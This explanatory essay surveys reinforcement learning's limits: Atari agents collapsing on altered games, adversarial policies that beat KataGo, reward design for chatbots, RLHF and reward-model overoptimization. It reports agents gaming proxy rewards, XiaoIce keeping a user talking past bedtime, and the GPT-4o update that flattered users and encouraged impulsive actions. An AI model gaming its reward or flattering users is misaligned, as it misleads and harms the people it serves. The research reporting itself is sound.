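IMPALA is the main exception among the agents that learn from images. Its average across the variations stayed above the level of professional game testers, and it lost only three points in the altered Pong. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting experience and updating its policy may help, but they did not isolate the cause, and IMPALA also used a more complex network than most of the others. Variations that make points easier to earn can inflate its average, because the researchers compared scores on the variations with professionals'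 scores on the original games. IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games that people also played.

The object-based agents coped well with changes of colour. One group, SCoBots, chooses actions with decision trees, which are branching rules about the objects. Its performance fell least overall, by about 20 per cent, and by less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game played still greatly reduced the object-based agents' performance, so information about the objects on the screen was not enough for them to adapt.

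The comparison somewhat favored people. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents could not. People also always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They had a lifetime of experience too, which presumably taught them that stationary cars are easy to walk around. These advantages help explain why people improved, but not why an agent that scored 13,525 in Kangaroo scored zero once the enemies were gone.

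*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. The team rebuilt Atari games as programs that are easier to modify, trained PPO agents on 15 of them and tested the agents on altered versions. Scores fell on most variations and rarely rose. The researchers warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. One HackAtari version of River Raid, for example, restricts shooting to obstacles that the player cannot avoid. People found that version easier, but an agent that had learned to earn points by shooting had to play quite differently.

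### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Atari agents practise against fixed scripts. Self-play seems to protect an agent better, because its opponent improves along with it and can punish its mistakes. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested how close KataGo came to this ideal. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it learns through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

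The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

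The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a few stray enemy stones can prevent a player from scoring the territory around them, even if people would remove those stones before counting. KataGo had trained under these rules but still misjudged the position and lost.

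Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting the adversary capture it. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

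The adversary beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting one particular weakness, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. Other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against had the same weakness, and human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found and removed any easy-to-find weakness. By the equal-return argument, this one may have survived because a policy that misjudges the trap gets as much reward in training as one that evaluates it correctly, if neither copy of the program makes the odd moves that lead to it. KataGo had trained on an enormous variety of positions, but nearly all of them came from games between players that favored the same kinds of moves.

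*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting some of the program's self-play games from positions based on the attack. The share of such games began at 0.08 per cent in December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries soon beat it in other ways.

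For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker within the round, but the next attacker found another variation of the trap.

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch to top human level. The new program had the same weakness, even though a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, while a convolutional network builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. This suggests that the convolutional design was not the only reason the program failed to follow large rings of stones.

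| Repair | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, up to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| More trap positions, up to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| The same separately trained attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

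The repairs made the program harder to beat. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations rarely won when it ran 4,096. But KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 512 simulations, and training this attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the repaired program. Another attacker, trained against the December 2023 version, found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It won 91 per cent of its games at 512 simulations.

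To a person, the variations of the ring trap look similar and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the forms it had practised without learning the general rule. With the convolutional network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. They suggest that an agent may stop exploring too soon if its only opponent has the same strength and approach to the game. They could not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

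### One network for each game

AlphaZero's designers fitted each network to one game's board and moves, so a chess network could not accept a Go position as input. This limitation comes from the network's design, so it is weak evidence about what the network learned.

Variants of chess are more informative, since the board and pieces can stay the same. DeepMind used AlphaZero to explore altered rules, including chess without castling, and trained the program from scratch for each set. A network trained on standard chess could still have played legally, because the program removes illegal moves from its output. But its evaluations would have come from games in which players could castle their kings to safety. Retraining was an easy way to get a strong player, so DeepMind's choice does not show how badly the old network would have done.

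### The score or the training world

The computed reward and the unvarying world usually occur together, so either might seem to cause this narrowness. Several results make it possible to separate their effects.

Shortcut learning also occurs without any reward. Blüml and colleagues point out that researchers had already documented it in image recognition. Networks there learn from labelled pictures rather than from a score for their actions, yet they can still rely on a background or texture that happens to accompany the right label. Removing the computed reward would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

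Before retraining, KataGo lost nearly every game to the original adversary at the superhuman setting. Its developer then added positions from the trap to its training and left the reward unchanged, and the retrained program lost no games to that adversary. Because the trap now came up in training, the same reward could reinforce a policy that handled that version of it.

Training can also produce narrow players in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a test on Overcooked, in which two players prepare meals together. An agent trained through self-play earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The partner's training method was designed to rule out simple sabotage, so the low score reflected the agent's inability to work with unfamiliar but sensible behaviour.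 In another game, agents that had trained with such partners still scored highly with new partners trained to expose their weaknesses.

The form of the input matters too. Many object-based agents receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. In the game Asterix, a cauldron just to the right of the player then has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured positions from the player's character instead. If everything on the screen moves by the same amount b, the shift cancels out:

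(object + b) − (player + b) = object − player

The researchers trained otherwise identical agents on the same games and rewards, giving some screen coordinates and others relative coordinates. On HackAtari variations, performance fell by 30 per cent with screen coordinates and by 4 per cent with relative ones. The gain depended on people knowing which object to measure from. In a separate game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode when coordinates were measured from the player and 1.4 when they were measured from a fixed landmark.

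An ordinary image-based agent lost only 7 per cent in the same HackAtari test, far less than in the collapses Blüml and colleagues reported in many games. But it lost 88 per cent when the researchers shifted the picture without changing the arrangement of the objects. The average drop for image-based agents therefore depends heavily on which variations are tested.

The evidence suggests that the training world is the main cause of narrowness, though the learner's design affects how far its skill extends beyond that world. Adding variety may not always produce general skill. Nine rounds of retraining exposed KataGo to many forms of one trap, but it remained vulnerable to others. Blüml and colleagues note that agents have still learned the wrong goal in games that generate new levels automatically. Variety lets the reward distinguish between two policies only if it includes situations in which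 they act differently.

The score can also add problems. In Kangaroo, the player must reach a captive joey, but the game also awards points for punching monkeys, and agents learned to put fighting ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys disappeared, the agents' score dropped to zero or nearly zero. More varied levels might not correct that preference if fighting remained the best way to earn points. In Pong and Go, the score measured exactly what the designers wanted, but the agents still learned policies that failed in unfamiliar situations.

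## Why no rule scores a conversation

Games come with a score, but anyone who wants to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning has to decide first what to score. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nothing suitable exists. Their argument is part of a wider case that general AI is impossible, but it can stand alone:

1. Reinforcement learning works only where a machine can score the results of its own decisions automatically.
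2. Conversation has no winning that a machine could score "generally, and repeatedly, and consistently, and automatically".
3. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot produce convincing dialogue systems.

They accept that the method can work a little beyond games. A cleaning robot, for example, could earn a point for each piece of debris it removes. They also see commercial value in narrow dialogue systems, such as those that reserve hotel rooms. Their argument concerns social chat, where people may bring up anything.

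A program might instead infer the reward from recordings of people talking. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) describes *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program is given examples of behaviour and looks for a reward function whose best policy would behave much like them. Landgrebe and Smith reject this approach because conversations vary so much that too few patterns recur often enough to learn from. Recordings also leave out how each speaker understood the other. For example, "Let's go downtown", said in Berlin, can mean at least two districts, and the words alone don't show which one the speaker meant.

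The second premise needs to specify a *meaningful* reward, because a simple turn count meets all four of Landgrebe and Smith's demands. A program can count the turns in any conversation, as often as anyone likes, and get the same answer every time. When Landgrebe and Smith discuss actual chatbots, they deny that anyone can define a meaningful reward. Uc-Cetina and colleagues mention a simple reward for language tasks, +1 for every optimal action, but it requires someone to already know the best thing to say. By 2019 designers had tried several measures that did not require this knowledge.

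### Three formulas for a good reply

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues tried to fix two faults in chatbots trained to predict the next line of a dialogue. These chatbots often answered "I don't know", which fits almost any remark, and when two of them talked together, they soon began to repeat themselves. The researchers gave each reply a reward with three parts.

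- *Ease of answering:* r₁ = −(1/N_S) Σ_s (1/N_s) log p(s | a). Here a is the chatbot's reply, s runs through a list of N_S = 8 dull responses, and N_s is the number of words in s. A separate network, trained on subtitles, estimates the probability p that s would come next. The reward is high if the reply is unlikely to provoke a dull response.
- *New information:* r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂). The network represents the agent's previous turn and its present one as lists of numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the cosine measures how similar they are. A similarity of 0.9 earns about 0.11, and a similarity of 0.3 earns about 1.20.
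- *Coherence:* r₃ adds the log-probability of the reply given the two turns before it to the log-probability of the turn it answers given the reply, each divided by length. It is low for replies that have nothing to do with what came before.

The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Two agents talked to each other for up to five turns, and training adjusted their policy to increase the total reward over the conversation. In tests, their conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for the system they started from. Human judges then compared the two systems.

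| Judges' question | New system preferred | Earlier system preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Landgrebe and Smith call the results "appalling". The judges preferred the new system's conversations by six to one, but the earlier system was a low standard for comparison, and the judges only read exchanges between two programs. Landgrebe and Smith object to this use of synthetic conversations, which may differ greatly from conversations with people.

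The agents' mistakes exposed gaps in the reward. They learned to end their turns with a question, which makes a turn easy to answer. When asked for its full name, the chatbot replied, "What's yours?" In one simulated conversation, the two agents kept asking for each other's name and age, and both kept answering that they were Daniel, aged twelve. A person would have noticed the loop, but the penalty for repetition missed it because each agent's turn differed from its previous one.

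Li and colleagues attribute such loops to the agents' short memory, since their state held only the last two turns. Landgrebe and Smith similarly object that dialogue lacks the Markov property, because speakers can suddenly return to something said much earlier. Including the whole conversation so far in the state would meet that objection, but it would not prevent the evasive answer about the name. Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation, and they would have preferred rewards from people.

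Adding more terms also forces designers to trade one quality against another. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a chatbot meant to teach its users. When the researchers rewarded only the amount of information it covered, it became incoherent and did worse than the baseline. When they rewarded only coherence, it conveyed too little. Rewarding both worked better, but someone still had to decide how to weight them. A chatbot's designers have no final result against which to check such choices, as OpenAI Five's designers did when their team won or lost.

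### Counting turns

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures its success by expected *conversation-turns per session*, the average number of turns in a conversation. The paper averages over millions of users and one to six months because a single session is easy to prolong with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people return to a chatbot that relies on them.

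XiaoIce's average conversation grew from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the August 2016 version. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the team's own study. Landgrebe and Smith doubted that behaviour tuned to this measure would impress anyone, and thought no sane user would form a lasting relationship with XiaoIce. But Zhou and colleagues report 660 million users by 2018, and one typed conversation of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours.

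That conversation scored very highly on Zhou and colleagues' own measure, the turn count, because it was so long. But they worried that people might become addicted or cut themselves off by talking only to XiaoIce, and Microsoft introduced a 30-minute limit on sessions to make users take breaks.

The same conflict appears on a smaller scale in the XiaoIce component that changes the subject when a user seems bored. It looks for replies such as "OK" and "I see", and in a month-long test it added half a turn to the average conversation. In the team's example, a user says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce keeps him talking by bringing up a song. He liked the song, but the number of turns would have risen just as much if he had needed the sleep.

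The measure also missed improvements. A new module for recognising users' feelings made no significant difference to the number of turns, yet the number of active users in the test grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Useful services can also lower the average number of turns per session. If half of all sessions last 23 turns and the other half are two-turn questions about the weather, the average is 12.5, although nobody has received worse service.

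XiaoIce is a better test of turns as a measure of conversation than of reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues describe social chat as a Markov decision process with turns as the reward, but engineers wrote many of XiaoIce's rules by hand and chose new features by testing them on groups of users. Zhou and colleagues left joint training by reinforcement learning to future work, and said it would require a model of what motivates people to converse.

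### Tay and the aim of engagement

People often cite Tay, another Microsoft chatbot, as a warning about rewarding engagement. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted many racist and abusive messages. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that the company had described Tay as "designed to engage and entertain people". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that Tay had discovered that racist insults were the best way to maximise engagement.

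Published accounts suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive language by imitation, which requires no reward. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) explains that engineers trained Tay on public data and comedians' lines, then let it pick up language from the people it talked to. Users of the message board 4chan organised an attack, partly through a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay also began to produce some of their language unprompted. Microsoft declined to explain the algorithm, as WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported, so nobody outside the company knows whether Tay had a numerical reward for engagement.

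Tay achieved the engagement Microsoft wanted. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported more than 50,000 followers and 96,000 tweets. A reward based on followers or replies would have scored the episode as a success. In chess self-play, a hostile opponent provides useful practice because the rules still determine who won. Tay's attackers, by contrast, supplied the material it learned from, and nothing in the exchange marked that material as bad.

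### Finding a restaurant

Booking a table is easier to score, because the restaurant's records show whether the table is booked for the right time and number of people. Researchers were training systems for similar tasks well before modern chatbots. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes a telephone service covering about 150 places to eat in Cambridge. Callers could narrow the search by food, area and price, then ask for details such as the address. The reward was

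R = 20 × success − N

where success is 1 or 0 and N is the number of turns. A successful call of six turns earns 14, and a failed one earns −6.

Each extra turn lowers this reward but raises XiaoIce's measure. Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021), in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, also describe how designers penalise extra questions in a system that fills in forms but reward length in a system that chats. Whether more turns are better depends on what the person came for.

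In experiments, a program can check whether a call succeeded because the researchers have told the callers what to ask for. *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning* (2016) compared the system's answers with the assigned task and also asked callers whether the call had succeeded. The researchers trained only on calls where the check and the caller agreed, which suggests that the two sometimes differed.

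Later tests of customer-service agents use a similar method. In *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer follows hidden instructions, and the agent can look up and change records. The reward is 1 only if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. Otherwise it is 0. *Counsel* (2026) calls this an objective, programmatic measurement of whether the agent fulfilled the request.

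That objectivity depends on how people write the tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that each instruction allows only one correct outcome, but real customers may not know what they want, or may change their minds. The formula also gives a rude agent the same reward as a polite one if both make the right changes and pass on the right facts. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares τ-bench with ToolSandbox, a test that adds intermediate milestones and forbidden events. These catch more errors, but someone still has to specify them in advance.

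### Matters of principle and matters of cost

In open conversation nobody has specified the right outcome, and people disagree about it. After a bad day, one person wants advice and another wants sympathy. Zhou and colleagues point out that even "Yes" can offend in some contexts. Paying for more opinions would not make people agree, so the difficulty is one of principle. No program can compute the single correct score if there isn't one. AlphaZero's designers could take the score from the rules of chess. Designers of a conversational system can still train it, but they have to decide whose judgement counts, such as each user's own or the average of a panel.

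Many effects of a conversation appear later, or outside it. The reward in chess also comes late, but a rule can still score the game because the finished game contains its result. A transcript does not show whether the advice worked. Suppose two people have word-for-word the same conversation about leaving a job, and a year later one is glad and the other regrets it. A rule that scores only the transcript must give both conversations the same score. At best it can predict how such conversations turn out on average, and more computing power would not remove that limit. The main obstacle to finding out what happened to each person is cost, although researchers would also have to separate the effect of the conversation from everything else that happened that year.

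The remaining difficulty is simulating the other person. Ilya Sutskever suggested to Quanta Magazine that dialogue systems might train by talking to themselves. But no rule determines which of two chatbots did well, and the pair can settle into habits that suit only each other, as the two Daniels did. Designers can build simulated users instead, but Patlan and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of how good these are.

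A chatbot can practice with real people. By May 2018, XiaoIce and its users had produced more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, roughly eight times the number of moves in AlphaZero's chess training. But collecting them took four years, and XiaoIce's mistakes affected the people it talked to.

Nobody can replay a conversation exactly. After an unkind remark, there is no way to return the same person to the moment before it and try a kinder one. Companies work around this by giving two versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users and comparing the averages. This can show which version works better overall, but not which reply would have been better for a particular person.

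### Automatic scores without a written rule

Landgrebe and Smith's second premise is therefore convincing for rewards that designers write by hand. Their first premise, however, requires only that a machine assign the scores, which it can do without hand-written rules. People can often tell which of two replies is better without being able to say why, and a network can learn to predict their judgements. This network, called a *reward model*, can then score new replies automatically.

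People can judge a chatbot's own replies directly. The objection to inverse reinforcement learning concerns rewards inferred from recordings, so it does not rule out learning from these judgements. Learning also does not always require situations to recur. AlphaZero's network learned to evaluate Go positions it had never seen, although it had an unlimited supply of exact results to learn from. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can learn to evaluate new conversations from a limited number of human judgements.

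ADEM, a learned measure from 2017, uses the conversation so far to score a response from 1 to 5. According to Zhou and colleagues, its makers found that it matched human ratings better than older measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference answer. Two years later, however, other researchers got it to give wrong scores by reversing the order of the words in a response.

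## Learning the reward from human judgement

A network can learn people's preferences only from examples, and people judge slowly. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games, all scored automatically by the rules of chess. A person who spent five seconds judging each one would need about seven years without a break. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* needs far fewer judgements because people compare only some of the agent's outputs, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the rest.

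*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model kept learning from these choices while the agent practised on the rewards the model predicted. People usually took three to five seconds per pair and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

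In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents made progress in most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers then tried tasks for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

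These experiments removed only one of the four closed-world conditions, the computable score. The researchers could still run the simulated robots and games as often as they liked.

### From choices to a score

The reward model gives each output a number, r. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

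P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two options have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers the first is 0.5. If the first option's reward is higher by 1, the probability rises to about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo scale for chess players.

Suppose the untrained model gives answer A a reward of 0.2 and answer B a reward of 1.2. It predicts a 27 per cent chance that a person will choose A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss, which raises A's reward and lowers B's. If the rewards move to 1.0 and 0.4, the predicted chance rises to 65 per cent and the loss falls to 0.44. The model computes rewards from the content of the answers, so the adjustment also changes the rewards of other answers that resemble A or B. A limited number of comparisons can therefore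 train the model to score answers nobody has judged.

Only differences between rewards matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning, unlike a win in chess. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

### InstructGPT

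Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model. GPT-3 had learned through *pretraining*, which trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. It wrote fluently but often failed to do what people asked. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories.

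Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the frog story. They worked in three steps, with about 40 contractors as labellers:

1. The labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict them.
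3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the model after the first step. The second term penalises drift from that earlier model. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer of 200 *tokens* (words or parts of words) receives a reward of 2. If the new policy makes each token 10 per cent more likely than the old model did, the log of the ratio is 200 × log 1.1, or about 19. The penalty is then 1.9, which cancels nearly all the reward. Training therefore favours large changes to the policy only where they raise the reward a lot.

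Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3's.

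### Starting from a fluent model

Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves, GPT-3 could already write a story, so the reward only had to make the right kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The reward model also began as a language model, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons. A drift penalty would make no sense for AlphaZero, whose first policy was worthless, but it suited InstructGPT because the first policy already contained most of what the finished system could do.

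The training also did not have to simulate the user's replies, because each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one reward. As a result, the reward could not reflect anything that happened after the answer.

InstructGPT followed some instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although very little of its human feedback involved either. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure how often it happened. The game-playing agents had no comparable knowledge to draw on outside their training games.

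Labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6 per cent accuracy. A network can therefore learn to predict a labeller's judgement of new answers about as well as another labeller could. But because of cost, only one labeller judged most pairs, which hid many disagreements. Most labellers were English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia, and they followed OpenAI's instructions.

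Those instructions probably made InstructGPT more likely to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. Ouyang and colleagues had told the labellers to reward humility, and they suspect that the labellers therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

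In Go, more training against the score is safe because the results of later games correct the network's wrong predictions. A reward model's errors are not corrected unless people supply new judgements. The model learned from answers given by earlier policies, and training pushes the new policy towards answers that those policies rarely or never gave.

Two kinds of error then matter, and the simpler one is noise. Suppose the model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error that varies as much as the quality does. An answer that scores 2 points above average will, on average, be only 1 point better than average, because half of its lead comes from the error. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but on average by only half the gain in score.

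The other kind can make answers worse. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons people made, the reward model may have learned to always score longer answers higher. A policy trained on those scores will write longer and longer answers, and at some point the quality will begin to fall while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

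They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used d, the square root of the *KL divergence*. This divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's drift penalty, taken over the new policy's answers. The gold score followed these formulas:

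Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the one in the drift penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, reinforcement learning would give these gold scores:

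| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 (the peak) | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Past a distance of 7.4, the policy in this example is worse than the one it started from, even though its score from the smaller reward model may still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

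Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A drift penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy stopped at a shorter distance, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

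Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula predicts that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but an earlier result supports the general idea. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

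Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred answers from policies trained this way.

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the question again in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion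 comparisons.

For the smallest reward model, growth in line with log M fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Growth in line with M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues tested how well a reward model selects among existing answers, and did not train a policy or use human judgements.

All these measurements also use the labels as ground truth, but people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

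### Feedback from users

OpenAI ran into that problem when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it published no figure for the benefit. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

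An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

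OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a flaw in those ratings as a measure. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

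OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and published no test that separated their effects. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

More thumbs ratings would probably not have helped, because the ratings reflect users' real reactions, and people can like an answer that does them no good. XiaoIce's turn count had the same weakness. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, went wrong because they predicted the gold model's preferences badly.

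Trainers can avoid experimenting on real people by using a language model as a simulated user. They can then replay the conversation from any point, but they still have to decide what counts as a good conversation. The agent may also learn to handle the simulated user's habits rather than those of real people, as happened with Li and colleagues' paired chatbots.

### Rubrics and reference answers

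Many designers now give the judge more guidance. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, with a weight for each item. A language model acts as the judge and marks each item as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of items met:

r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to naming the main danger sign, 3 to saying when to see a doctor and 2 to avoiding jargon. An answer that does only the first two earns 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a rubric with one item, such as "matches the known answer", is the same as a verifiable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards on closed problems and rubrics on open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

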